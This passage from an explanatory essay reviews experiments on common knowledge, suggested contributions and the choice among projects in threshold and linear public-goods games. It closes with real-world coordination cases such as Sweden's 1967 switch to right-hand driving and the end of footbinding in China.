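The two conditions also differ by more than one level of knowledge. Participants with private knowledge had no assurance that anyone else knew the threshold, and the wording may have raised a doubt they would not otherwise have had. The experiment had no condition in which people knew that the others knew the threshold but did not have common knowledge of it. Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, included such a middle level in a study of 133 American children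 aged six to nine. The children heard three stories about a risky joint venture for two players. They were more willing to try it when they knew that the other player knew the payoff than when they had only private knowledge, and more willing still with common knowledge.

### Whether expectations explain the effect

Deutchman and colleagues propose that common knowledge works by making people more certain about what the others will do. To test this, they asked participants how many of the other five would give. In the second and third experiments, they also asked participants to rate their certainty in that forecast from 0 to 100.

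Common knowledge raised the average forecast of the number of contributors by about 0.3, and average certainty in the forecast by 9 or 10 points. People who forecast more contributors, or were more certain of their forecasts, were more likely to give. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of common knowledge on giving ran through forecasts and certainty. Forecasts accounted for roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the effect, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate analysis, certainty accounted for a little over half of the effect.

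The researchers assigned the information at random, so there is good evidence that it affected people's forecasts. The evidence that forecasts affected giving is weaker, because the researchers measured the forecasts but did not control them. People who are inclined to give may expect others to be similar, so their inclination may produce the forecast. Deutchman and colleagues reduced this problem by asking half the participants for a forecast before they chose and by paying 10 cents for accuracy. The order of the questions made no difference, which counts against the idea that people invented forecasts to justify a choice they had just made. However, people could still have projected their own inclinations onto others before choosing.

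It is also unclear whether uncertainty itself affects giving. A participant who is certain that nobody else will give has no reason to give. Common knowledge made people both more optimistic and more certain, but the analyses treated these two changes separately, so they cannot show that certainty had an effect of its own.

When only four people had to give, anyone who expected four or five others to give could earn 20 cents more by not giving. Yet across all thresholds, people who expected more contributors were more likely to give. They seem to have been guided more by a wish to do what others do than by whether their own contribution would be decisive. A stronger test would be to tell participants, at random, that many or few others had given and see how they respond.

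### When nobody knows the threshold

In another condition, participants were told that there was a threshold but that nobody in the group knew its size. They gave less often than when the threshold was common knowledge (77 per cent against 83 per cent in the third experiment) and about as often as when it was private knowledge. They tended to guess a threshold somewhere in the middle.

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found that an unknown threshold could do much more damage. Every group in their experiment provided the public good when it knew the exact threshold, but groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, especially if they also didn't know how likely its possible values were. They coped better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

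The five-person example shows why uncertainty about the threshold can hurt coordination. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 40 or 60 tokens, and contributors get no refund. If everyone gives 12, the fund reaches 60 and each person ends up with 33. If one person gives nothing, the fund falls to 48, but it still has an even chance of success, and that person ends up with 32.5 on average. Giving nothing costs only half a token, compared with 15 when the threshold is known to be 50. Everyone giving 8 is also an equilibrium, although the project then fails half the time. So even when the odds are common knowledge, the group still has to choose between a total of 60, which guarantees success, and a total of 40, which requires smaller contributions.

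Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, compared groups whose contributions add up with groups whose success depends on the lowest contribution, as in the minimum-effort game. Uncertainty about the threshold did more harm in the second type of group, where generous members cannot make up for someone else's low contribution.

More recently, Luistro Jonsson, Jonsson and Han (2025) found in *Cooperation in the face of disaster* that an uncertain threshold can also raise contributions. They put 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines into fixed groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every player divided 20 units between a private account and a group account, which grew by 60 per cent. In the basic disaster version, the computer checked some rounds at random. If the group had given less than 60 of its 80 units in a checked round, its members lost everything they had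 earned so far.

Groups that faced such losses contributed 27 per cent more than groups that did not, and their contributions rose over time while those of the other groups fell. Groups still failed 42 per cent of the checks. Players gave no more when the chance of a check in each round was 40 per cent than when it was 10 per cent. But they gave significantly more when the threshold was a random number from 50 to 70 than when it was always 60, and their contributions moved towards the 70 that would guarantee safety.

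The size of the possible loss may explain the contrast with Dannenberg and colleagues' result. In the example with a threshold of 40 or 60, someone who withholds 12 tokens loses half a token on average if success is worth 25 tokens to each person, but 13 if it is worth 50. Groups that could lose all their earnings had a similarly strong reason to aim for the top of the range. Their members also knew the range and learned the threshold after every round. The finding concerns only how much they gave, though, and a group that gives 70 units in a round that needed 50 avoids the loss but gives 20 more than necessary.

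### When people do not know what the others gain

A group may know how much a project costs without knowing what it is worth to each member. Marks and Croson used groups of five students at Longwood College in Virginia to test whether this matters. Each group played 25 rounds together. In each round, every student had 55 tokens worth one cent each, and the group had to contribute at least 125 tokens in total. If it succeeded, one member received 20 cents and the others received 30, 55, 65 and 80 cents. If it failed, the members got their contributions back.

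| What students knew about the benefits | Success rate | Rounds in which the group reached an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| All five amounts | 48% | 4% |
| Their own amount and the total | 56% | 5% |
| Only their own amount | 54% | 6% |

Groups with less information were no less successful, and average contributions were nearly the same, at about 124 tokens. Students who knew only their own amount could not work out whether the project was worth its cost to the group. This suggests that people don't always need common knowledge of an outcome's benefits to aim for it. But the students still shared a clear target, since everyone knew that the group needed 125 tokens, and the refund meant that nobody lost money by trying.

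With only five groups per condition, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. Success rates ranged from 32 to 76 per cent even among groups with the same information. Marks and Croson's conclusion that a little knowledge can be dangerous is also doubtful. They based it on the fact that contributions moved towards 125 over time in the other two conditions but not when students knew the total. According to their estimates, however, the groups that knew the total started closer to 125, so they had less room to improve. By the last round they were about 6.5 tokens from the target, compared with about 8 for groups that knew everything.

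### Talking about who will pay

When only some members have to give, a group can know the threshold and still not know who should contribute. Suppose a project needs two of three people and is worth 10 to each, and contributing would cost them 2, 4 and 9. The total cost is lowest if the first two contribute. But if each person's cost is private, the one with a cost of 4 has a reason to claim that it is 9 and leave the job to the others. The others know this, so they have little reason to believe anyone who claims a high cost.

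Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2015), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, studied groups of three in which at least two members had to contribute and each knew only their own cost of contributing. Before deciding, members of different groups could send one of two messages, send a number from a larger set, or chat freely by text. Only free chat improved the groups' results significantly. Groups that chatted did as well as theory allows when people can misstate their costs.

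Free chat lets people propose who should contribute and respond to each other's proposals, which is hard to do with a single number. It also lets them make promises and build goodwill, so its success does not show that the groups' problem was a lack of information. The meta-analysis by Croson and Marks also found that communication helps, but Feige notes that this finding rested on only two versions of one 1983 experiment, in which members talked face to face.

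## Suggested shares and the choice among several projects

When group members can't talk freely, a fundraiser or an experimenter can still show them who should pay what by suggesting an amount to each member. Whether the group needs this help depends largely on how alike its members are.

### Who gives how much

The five people in the earlier example have equal means, gain equally from success and need to raise 50 tokens. They might think it fair to share the cost equally, to pay in proportion to what they gain, or to pay so that everyone ends up equally well off. Each person gives 10 tokens under all three rules. Anyone can work this out alone and expect the others to get the same answer.

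Now suppose success is worth 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 tokens to the five people. The total benefit is still 125, but the rules no longer give the same shares.

| Value of success to the person | Equal shares | In proportion to value | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 35 | 10 | 14 | 20 |

Each column adds up to 50, and each is an equilibrium. But if the two people who gain least go by equal gains and the two who gain most go by equal shares, the fund gets only 35 tokens and the project fails, though all five may believe they contributed their fair share. Common knowledge of the target and of everyone's values doesn't prevent this.

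If values differ more, equal shares may not be an equilibrium. In Marks and Croson's experiment, an equal share of the target was 25 tokens, but one member stood to gain only 20. If everyone had given half of their benefit, they would have reached the target exactly. Students who knew their own benefit and the total could have worked that out, yet their groups often failed. Either the rule didn't occur to them or they doubted that the others would follow it.

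A suggested contribution points all members to the same way of splitting the cost. Marks, Schansberg and Croson (1999), in *Using suggested contributions in fundraising for public good*, tested such suggestions with threshold public goods. The suggestions had no effect when all members valued the good equally. When values differed, suggestions made groups more likely to fund the good, more people gave the suggested share, and the group divided the cost more fairly. Croson and Marks (2001), in *The Effect of Recommended Contributions in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, also found that recommendations significantly increased the chance of efficient provision when values differed, but the evidence was less compelling when values were equal.

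This is the pattern to expect if suggestions work by showing people which split to aim for, since people with equal values already know this. If suggestions worked mainly through moral pressure or respect for the experimenter, they should have helped equal groups as well.

It is a little surprising that they didn't, because public advice helped fixed groups in the minimum-effort game even though the best outcome was obvious there too. One possible reason is that a person facing a threshold can give less than the suggested share and hope that someone else will make up the difference, whereas in the minimum-effort game no one can make up for another person's low effort.

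Unequal resources can cause similar trouble. In *Public Goods*, a survey of experiments, Ledyard (1993) reports two studies by Suleiman and Rapoport with groups of five. Each member had 5 tokens in the first study, while the members had 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 tokens in the second.

| Tokens needed | Success rate, equal means | Success rate, unequal means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 80% |
| 15 | 80% | 65% |
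| 20 | 39% | 12% |

With a target of 20 tokens, an equal share is 4, which is more than the poorest member of an unequal group has. At this target, groups with equal wealth gave about 18 tokens on average, and groups with unequal wealth gave about 15. These averages come from two separate studies, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the gap.

### Naming the people who must give

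Even when people are all alike, they sometimes can't divide the cost equally, because each must give a fixed amount or nothing and the project needs contributions from only some of them. The group then has to settle who will give.

Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, offered small groups a public good if enough members contributed. Groups that could talk worked out how many contributors they needed and named exactly that many people, which the researchers call designating a minimal contributing set. These groups always got the good, with almost no waste. Groups that could not talk failed to get it 35 per cent of the time, and slightly over half of those that succeeded had more contributors than they needed.

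Ledyard describes a related 1986 experiment by the same researchers and a colleague. Its payoffs show why naming people helps. Seven people had $5 each and could give it or keep it. In one version, if at least three gave, everyone received $10, including those who had kept their money. One person's final amount depended on how many of the other six gave, as follows.

| Own choice | Fewer than 2 others give | Exactly 2 others give | 3 or more others give |
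|---|---|---|---|
| Give | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Keep | $5 | $5 | $15 |

Giving earns a person $5 if exactly two others give and loses her $5 otherwise, so it raises her expected earnings only if the chance that exactly two others give is above 50 per cent. Suppose that each of the other six gives independently with the same probability. The chance that exactly two of them give is then at most about 33 per cent, so a person who cares only about her own earnings should keep her money, however likely she thinks each of the others is to give.

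Suppose the group has named Ann, Bob and Carol, and nobody expects the other four to give. Ann's $5 makes the difference whenever Bob and Carol both give. She does better to give if she is at least 71 per cent sure that each of them will, which is almost the same confidence that the 7-or-10 stag hunt requires. The other four do best to keep their money if they expect the three to give. Naming a fourth contributor as a reserve would undo this, because each of the four could then hope that the other three would be enough. If each gives with the same probability, the chance that exactly two of the other three give is never above 44 per cent.

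Van de Kragt and colleagues use the term criticalness for this property, where the project fails if any named person doesn't give and all the named people know this. They argue that it is reasonable for a named person to give because the others are in the same position and can be expected to be reasonable too. They grant that whether giving is the best choice still depends on what the others do. In *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, Rapoport (1985) works out which choice has the highest expected value in this kind of experiment under three assumptions about what each person expects of the others.

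People gave more often than they should have according to these calculations. In the 1986 experiment, 51 per cent gave when the project needed three contributors and 64 per cent when it needed five. Refunding contributors when the project failed raised these figures only to 61 and 65 per cent. A different rule, which ensured that people who kept their money ended up with no more than contributors when the project succeeded, raised them to 86 and 93 per cent. In this experiment, the hope of benefiting from other people's money seems to have held people back more than the fear of losing their own, and someone named as a contributor has little reason for that hope.

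But the groups in the 1983 experiment named contributors while talking, and talking may have helped in other ways, as with free chat. According to Ledyard's survey, talking also increases giving when there is no threshold and no single person's gift is critical. In two other studies in the survey, however, communication had no discernible effect when there was a threshold. In a cleaner test, the experimenter would publicly name the contributors at random, without discussion.

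Being named a contributor is also a disadvantage, since with these payoffs contributors end up with $10 and the others with $15. Despite this inequality, van de Kragt and colleagues report that designating contributors reduced both conflict over what people ought to do and the sense of risk. They acknowledge that unreasonable members become a bigger problem as groups grow, but argue that groups can adapt to reduce it.

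### Which project to fund

A group that has agreed on everyone's share can still fail if its members give to different projects. *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2014) studied this with 240 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bologna, who played in fixed groups of four for 12 rounds. In each round, everyone had 55 tokens, worth 2 points each if kept. A project needed 132 tokens. If it got them, each member received 1 point for every token in the project, plus a bonus of 30 points. If it fell short, the tokens were lost.

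When a group has only one project, each person earns 110 points by keeping everything, and 206 if all four give 33 tokens. Giving 33 is worthwhile if the chance that the other three do the same is at least 41 per cent. With four identical projects, even people who are all determined to give 33 will rarely succeed at first, because if each picks a project at random, the chance that all four pick the same one is 1 in 64.

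The researchers compared groups that had a single project with groups that had four. In one version, the four were identical. In another, one project paid the usual bonus of 30 and the others only 20, so it stood out as better. In a third, one paid 30 and the others 40, so it stood out as worse. In the last, the projects were identical, but the computer picked one at random and suggested it to the whole group.

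| Projects available | Average tokens given, out of 55 | Success in round 1 | Success in all rounds | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37.4 | 75% | 81% | 189 |
| Four identical | 28.3 | 0% | 48% | 143 |
| Four, one better | 36.2 | 75% | 81% | 188 |
| Four, one worse | 27.2 | 0% | 38% | 130 |
| Four identical, one featured at random | 30.2 | 58% | 63% | 166 |

Adding three identical projects reduced total giving by about a quarter and the success rate from 81 to 48 per cent. None of the 12 groups succeeded in the first round. Members could see after each round where the tokens had gone, and by the middle rounds about 60 per cent of groups were succeeding. The projects' names (square, trapezoid, rectangle and diamond) did little to help members choose the same one, and the computer shuffled the order on each person's screen. The square attracted somewhat more tokens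 than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Too many charities?* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, argues against the idea that people gave less because the number of options overwhelmed them. Giving did not fall when one of the four projects was clearly better, even though those participants had just as many options. Early failure seems to explain part of the drop. People gave about 8 tokens more in a round after their group had succeeded than after it had failed. Once the researchers allowed for this, the gap in giving between groups with one project and groups with four identical ones shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

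### Standing out by merit and by label

When one project was better than the other three, groups did as well as if it had been the only one. Its bonus was only 10 points higher, but with any given division of the cost, everyone earned more from it than from another project. Everyone could see the higher bonus and had no reason to expect the others to choose an inferior project.

The random suggestion worked less well. The experimenters read the instructions aloud, so everyone knew that the whole group would see the same suggestion and that the computer had chosen it by chance. Participants put nearly all the tokens they gave into the featured project, so the suggestion solved the problem of where to give. But they gave fewer tokens, and more participants gave nothing, than when one project was better. Perhaps a suggestion that everyone knows is arbitrary helps people choose the same project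 without making them more confident that the others will give.

That explanation is uncertain because each version had only 12 groups. Over all 12 rounds, groups with a featured project succeeded 63 per cent of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 81 per cent with a single project or the 48 per cent with four identical ones. The label clearly helped in the first four rounds, when groups with a featured project succeeded 63 per cent of the time and groups without one 27 per cent. After that, groups without a featured project largely caught up by watching where the tokens went.

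When a project stood out because it was worse than the others, most participants also ignored it. They gave it about 11 tokens each in the first round and fewer than 4 by the middle of the experiment, while they tried to agree on one of the three projects with a bonus of 40. With an equal split, each participant would have earned 216 points from any of those three, compared with 206 from the worse one. If everyone had chosen the worse project, they would have faced the same task as the groups with only one project, which averaged 189 points. Instead they averaged 130. In the first four rounds they averaged 69, well below the 110 they could have had by keeping all their tokens.

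Most of the students in Trento made the same mistake by choosing one of two identical 10s instead of the unique 9. The Bologna groups' mistake was more understandable, since a group that once agreed on a better project could keep earning more from it in every later round. Even in the last four rounds, though, they averaged 155 points, compared with 189 for groups with a single project. Common knowledge of the payoffs drew attention to the best projects, but there were three of them and nothing distinguished one from another.

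Scarce money was not the main cause of these failures. In another version, each person had 220 tokens, so a group could afford all four identical projects. Groups funded at least one project in 77 per cent of rounds but all four in only 24 per cent. People gave 44 per cent of their tokens, compared with 68 per cent when they had 55 tokens each and there was one project. Dividing the projects among members would have been easier here, because two people could fund one and still profit, but that also gave the other two a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Featuring one randomly chosen project drew more tokens to it but did not detectably change total giving, success or earnings.

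None of these versions offered refunds, so anyone who contributed to a project that failed lost their tokens. Crowdfunding sites usually return the money when a project fails, though donors may be unable to use it in the meantime. Corazzini and colleagues expect that donors who could get their money back would keep trying for longer, but that similar projects would still make it harder for donors to coordinate.

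## Public goods in which free riding always pays

When a public good has a threshold, one person's contribution can decide whether the group gets anything, so even a self-interested person may have good reason to give. Many shared benefits have no threshold. Economists study these using linear public goods, in which every contribution increases everyone's benefit but returns less to the giver than it costs.

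Suppose four people each have 20 tokens and decide at the same time how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, so each token contributed gives every member 0.4 tokens, including the contributor. The table shows how many tokens one of them, Ann, ends up with.

| Ann's choice | The other three give everything | The other three give nothing |
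|---|---|---|
| Gives everything | 32 | 8 |
| Gives nothing | 44 | 20 |

All four would rather have 32 tokens each than 20. But whatever the others do, each token Ann gives costs her 0.6, so she is 12 tokens better off keeping all 20 than giving them all. If people care only about their own tokens, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Public advice to give would not change this. Even if it made Ann certain that the others would give everything, she would get 32 by giving everything and 44 by giving nothing.

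### People who give if others do

The main reply is that many people do not care only about their own tokens. Conditional cooperators give more when others give more. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced a way to identify them. Each participant states how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The researchers then pick one member of each group at random and use that person's answers to set their contribution, based on what the others actually gave. The answers can therefore cost participants money, and participants do not have to guess what the others will give when answering.

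In groups of four with the example's return of 0.4 per token, half the participants were conditional cooperators and 30 per cent were free riders. Another 14 per cent gave more as others gave more up to a point, and less beyond it.

It is less clear why people answer this way. In *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2020) consider reciprocity, conformity and a dislike of inequality, but also confusion and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If confusion explains many of the answers, the method overstates how many people want to match others.

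A dislike of inequality can change the game. In a model that Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, people are less satisfied when they earn more or less than others. Suppose each token by which Ann is ahead of the others bothers her as much as losing 0.7 tokens. If the other three give everything and she gives nothing, she has 44 tokens and they have 24 each. Her lead of 20 bothers her as much as losing 14 tokens, so the result is worth 30 to her, compared with 32 if she gives everything too. If the others give nothing, she still prefers to keep her tokens.

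If all four people are like Ann, they face a coordination dilemma, even though the monetary payoffs are still those of a public good. Wolff (2025), in *Predicting voluntary contributions by “revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium”*, writes that people with social preferences may not be playing a public-good game even when the payoffs have this structure, and that this implication is often overlooked.

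This dilemma is risky, though. Suppose Ann expects the others either all to give everything or all to give nothing. Giving everything makes her better off by 2 if they give and worse off by at least 12 if they don't, so she needs to be at least 86 per cent sure that they will give, compared with 70 per cent in the 7-or-10 stag hunt.

### Knowing one another's preferences

Ann's confidence now matters, but she can infer little from the payoffs about what the others will do. She also has to know that they would rather give than take advantage of her. They need to know the same about her, and each needs to know that the others know it. Reading the rules aloud makes the number of tokens common knowledge, but it does not reveal who would prefer 32 tokens to 44.

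People are often wrong about other people's preferences. Wolff cites an experiment by Paul Healy in which participants correctly predicted how their opponent would rank the four outcomes of a simple game only 64 per cent of the time.

Learning the truth about the other members can also discourage people from giving. Suppose three members of a group of four always want to match the average of what the others give, and the fourth never gives. If the three plan to give 12 tokens each, each of them faces an average of 8 from the other members and would rather give 8. If they all plan to give 8, that average falls to about 5, and the process continues until they give nothing. If everyone knows that the group has even one free rider, the only equilibrium is therefore for nobody to give. If half of all people are conditional cooperators, only about 6 per cent of randomly formed groups of four consist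 entirely of them.

### How often cooperation is an equilibrium

People's answers about how much they would give, depending on what others give, can show which equilibria a particular group has. Suppose Ann and Bob can each give 0, 1 or 2. Ann would match whatever Bob gives. Bob would match Ann if she gives 0 or 1, but would give only 1 if she gives 2. Both giving 0 and both giving 1 are equilibria, but both giving 2 is not, because Bob would give less.

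In *What are the equilibria in public-good experiments?*, Wolff collected such answers from students at the University of Konstanz who had already taken part in public-goods experiments. He then worked out the equilibria for every group these students could have formed and compared the results with the predictions of Fehr and Schmidt's model.

| Group size and return per unit given | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Groups with several equilibria | Predicted by the model |
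|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, 0.50 | 236 | 60% | 23% | 37.7% | 6.4% |
| 2 people, 0.75 | 76 | 76% | 16% | 57.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 people, 0.67 | 82 | 48% | 21% | 31.3% | 16.0% |

The model's figure for groups of three is low because Fehr and Schmidt estimated that only 40 per cent of people dislike earning more than others enough to match their contributions in this game. Cooperation requires all three members to be such people, which happens in 6.4 per cent of groups. Based on the students' own answers, cooperation would be possible far more often.

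Even so, in 60 per cent of the possible groups of three, the only equilibrium was for nobody to give. About 21 per cent had both that equilibrium and one in which members gave at least 80 per cent of their money on average. On these figures, public knowledge of preferences could help a sizeable minority of groups to cooperate fully or nearly so, but most groups would learn that they had no equilibrium in which anyone gave.

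### Whether people find these equilibria

In Wolff, *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*, 188 of the students in the three-person game saw how both other members had answered before they chose their contributions. Twenty-six of their groups had several equilibria, but none of these groups reached one. Some participants could also click a button to list their group's equilibria, and about 90 per cent did, but the list did not help them reach one.

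This is a strict test, because a group failed if even one of its three members was a step away from an equilibrium. But the students also predicted one another poorly. After choosing, each could list up to four guesses about what the other two had given, and in groups with several equilibria, more than 80 per cent failed to include the right combination. About four in five students chose a contribution that was their preferred response to at least one of their guesses, so most did act on their expectations. Their main difficulty was predicting the others, although they had seen exactly how the others wanted to respond.

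Only six of the 34 groups whose sole equilibrium was for nobody to give reached it, so having several equilibria to choose from was not the only obstacle to reaching one. Up to a third of the participants in such groups seem to have expected substantial gifts even from free riders, who almost never gave.

In the simpler 2025 experiment, 152 people in Konstanz played in pairs. Each had 15 euros and could give any multiple of 3, and each euro given returned two thirds of a euro to each player. Everyone saw their partner's earlier answers. The participants' own answers predicted 51 per cent of choices exactly, assuming that each pair would choose the equilibrium with the highest total earnings. The assumption that everyone is selfish predicted 41 per cent.

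Fifty of the participants were in pairs with several equilibria. Wolff divided these participants by whether they expected others to give the same answers if asked again, and by whether their own answers stayed much the same when they repeated the task.

| Participants with several equilibria | Number | Chose the best equilibrium | Chose the lowest or average one | Chose another equilibrium | Chose none |
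|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 36% | 26% | 2% | 36% |
| Doubted that others' answers were stable | 18 | 28% | 11% | 11% | 50% |
| Trusted others' answers, but own answers varied | 16 | 38% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Trusted others' answers, and own answers were steady | 16 | 44% | 38% | 0% | 19% |

Among the choices that fitted an equilibrium, the best equilibrium was the most common, but a player who aimed for it could not count on the partner to do the same. Wolff notes a similar share, 31 per cent, among first-round choices in the original minimum-effort experiment. People who trusted their partners' answers chose an equilibrium more often, which fits the idea that preferences must be known. However, the shares choosing the best equilibrium, 28 and 44 per cent, represent only five and seven people.

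Wolff concludes that many public-good problems might be at least partly solvable if people could agree beforehand on how to choose among equilibria. Public advice to aim for the best equilibrium might produce that agreement, but the experiment does not test this because participants received no such advice.

### Selfish players who know that they are alike

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, future rounds can give even free riders a reason to cooperate. In *Making good cider out of bad apples* (2018), Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues tested whether knowing each other's type would help free riders cooperate. Gächter and Christian Thöni had earlier found that both the most and the least cooperative people gave more when they were grouped with others like themselves and told so. In 2017, though, Junikka and colleagues found that sorting people by type affected cooperation but telling them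 about the sorting did not.

Nagatsu and colleagues first asked 227 people online how they would respond to every possible contribution by a partner. They classified 56 per cent as conditional cooperators and 22 per cent as selfish, meaning that they never gave more than 5 of their 20 points. Of the 49 selfish people, 43 never gave anything.

Some of these people then came to a laboratory at Aarhus University in Denmark and played in pairs of the same type. Each player earned 30 points in a round if both gave everything and 20 if neither gave, while a lone free rider earned 35. In some sessions, players were told their own type and their partner's, and that their partner had been told the same. In the others, they were told only their own type.

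After ten rounds, everyone played ten more with a new partner. This time, both players announced before each round how much they expected the other to give. The announcements were not binding and did not affect their pay.

| Average given, out of 20 | Players | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 11 | Round 18 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, types known | 10 | 8.8 | 3.1 | 12.1 | 20.0 | 0.2 |
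| Selfish, types not known | 8 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Conditional cooperators, types known | 12 | 15.0 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Conditional cooperators, types not known | 16 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

Without announcements, selfish players who knew each other's type gave, if anything, less than those who didn't. When announcements were added, the selfish players who knew each other's type gave more and more, until all ten were giving everything by round 18. Announcements did not have this effect on selfish players who didn't know their partner's type.

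Nagatsu and colleagues suggest that two selfish players who recognise each other know there is nobody to exploit, so they can earn more only by cooperating. But each needs to know that the other sees it this way, and an announcement such as "I expect you to give 20" provides that assurance. They call this "solution thinking", which is close to team reasoning.

The players did not become less selfish. In the last round they announced that they expected about 16 points on average but gave almost nothing, since they had no later rounds to protect. Knowing the best joint result had helped them earlier because future rounds gave them something to lose. Under strict game-theoretic reasoning it should not have helped, since all of them knew when the game would end. If nobody gives in the last round, there is no reason to give in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

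This result comes from only five pairs. The researchers compared them with the four selfish pairs who did not know each other's type and reported a probability of 0.008 that chance would produce a difference this large. That is the lowest value their test can give for groups of five and four, and it means that each of the five pairs gave more than any of the four. But there was only one session of each kind, so anything unusual about a session could have affected all its pairs. No group played the second ten rounds without announcements, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from starting again with a new partner. Nagatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and invite others to repeat the experiment.

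### A shared goal before the game

Another experiment at Aarhus tested whether working towards a visible common goal makes people more willing to cooperate afterwards. In *Collective-Goal Ascription Increases Cooperation in Humans*, Mitkidis, Sørensen and colleagues (2013) had 48 students in 12 teams of four build a structure from 80 wooden blocks. Students followed on-screen instructions for which block each of them should place, where and when. Six teams could see a picture of the finished building, and the other six followed the same instructions without knowing what they were making.

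Each student then went to a separate room and played a public goods game once with an unnamed teammate. Both started with 100 Danish kroner. Each would end up with 150 if both gave everything, but if one gave everything and the other nothing, the free rider would have 175 and the partner 75.

| | Saw the goal | Did not see the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount given | 84.8 kroner | 50.2 kroner |
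| Median amount given | 100 kroner | 50 kroner |
| Average expected from the partner | 74 kroner | 54 kroner |

Students who had seen the goal gave 34.6 kroner more, an increase of about 69 per cent. (The paper misreports this as 34.6 per cent.) They also expected more from their partners, and within each condition the students who expected more gave more. This is consistent with conditional cooperation, although, as in the threshold experiments, the students' own inclination to give may explain their forecasts.

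The picture showed a goal for the building task, not the best outcome of the money game, so at most the experiment shows that a shared goal can affect expectations in a later task. Seeing the picture may just have put people in a better mood, since 75 per cent of those who saw it called the task entertaining, compared with 42 per cent of the others. The statistical tests also treat the 48 students as independent, though teammates had just spent time together. With only six teams in each condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

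### Shared goals in a climate game

The climate experiments by Li, Sewell and colleagues, in *The Climate Commons Dilemma*, were much larger. Each participant managed the economy of one imaginary country and chose how fast it should grow in each of 70 rounds. A country benefited immediately from its own growth, but that growth also raised emissions, which warmed the planet after a delay and eventually made growth harder for every country.

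The first experiment put 600 people from the United States into 150 groups of four. The researchers told half the groups to keep warming below 2°C and gave the rest no climate goal. They also told some groups to double the world economy and others to double their own. These two economic goals were equivalent if everyone met them, but groups with the shared goal grew more slowly and caused less warming. The climate goal also reduced warming. However, all participants received 3 dollars regardless of how they played, so they could not earn more by free riding.

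The second experiment had 741 participants in 83 larger groups, and players earned 10 cents for each point of growth in their own economy. Everyone had the climate goal. The researchers again varied whether the economic goal was shared, as well as what players believed about one another's knowledge. Some read that all players had received the same information about how the economy affected the climate, while others read that they might not have.

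The shared goal again slowed warming. Believing that everyone had the same information had different effects depending on the goal:

- In groups with a shared goal, the world economy grew faster without a clear increase in warming.
- In groups whose members each pursued their own goal, warming got worse, with little economic gain.

Li and colleagues suggest that shared knowledge helped players coordinate when they had a common aim but made the others compete harder. They did not test this explanation directly, and the pattern comes from a single experiment. The shared information was about how the climate system worked, so players could all know it and still disagree about how much growth to give up.

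The shared goal had an effect in both experiments, but in the second it may also have changed players' incentives. Players could earn a 1-dollar bonus for meeting the climate and economic goals. In groups with a shared goal, the economic goal depended on the world economy, so players could hold back their own growth and still hope for the bonus if others grew enough. In the other groups, holding back made it harder for players to reach their own economic target.

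Inequality between countries rose faster in groups with a shared goal, because some players restrained their growth much more than others. It rose more slowly when players believed that everyone had the same information, perhaps because they found it easier to match their own growth to that of the world economy, which they could see after every round.

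## Cases outside the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs and control what each participant is told, but outside the laboratory they usually have to work out afterwards what people wanted, what they knew about each other, and why they acted together or failed to.

In 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Its authorities preferred the right because the rest of continental Europe drove there, and foreign visitors caused accidents by using the wrong lane. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, points out that Swedes could not have switched one by one even if they had all wanted to, because anyone who drove on the right to show its advantages would have been killed. The authorities set one time for every driver, early on a Sunday morning, so nobody had to go first. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a local religious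 party decreed that pious people must drive on the right. This announcement was also public, but other drivers kept to the left, and the party withdrew the decree within two weeks after several serious accidents.

### Footbinding in China

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound the feet of young girls so tightly that many could barely walk as adults. Mackie argues that the practice lasted because families believed men would not marry a woman with natural feet. A family that stopped alone put its daughter's marriage at risk, so families whose children might marry one another had to stop together. On this account, the best outcome was marriage without footbinding. Women would have preferred it, and so would ordinary men, because healthier wives could work more and bear children more safely.

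Official bans on footbinding in 1665 and 1847 failed, even though the earlier one carried severe penalties. Influential scholars condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century, with no apparent effect. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Other reformers copied the pledge, and the Anti-Footbinding Society, which set up its headquarters in Shanghai in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members.

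The promise about sons protected the first families to stop, because it gave their daughters a group of possible husbands. In Mackie's account, the critical number is the smallest group whose members do better by stopping together, even if everyone else continues. The tipping point is the number of families beyond which those outside the group also do better by stopping. Mackie compares this to a theatre in which everyone is standing. One person who sits down sees nothing. If a whole column sits, its members get a poorer view but rest their legs, and once enough columns are sitting, everyone else will want to sit too.

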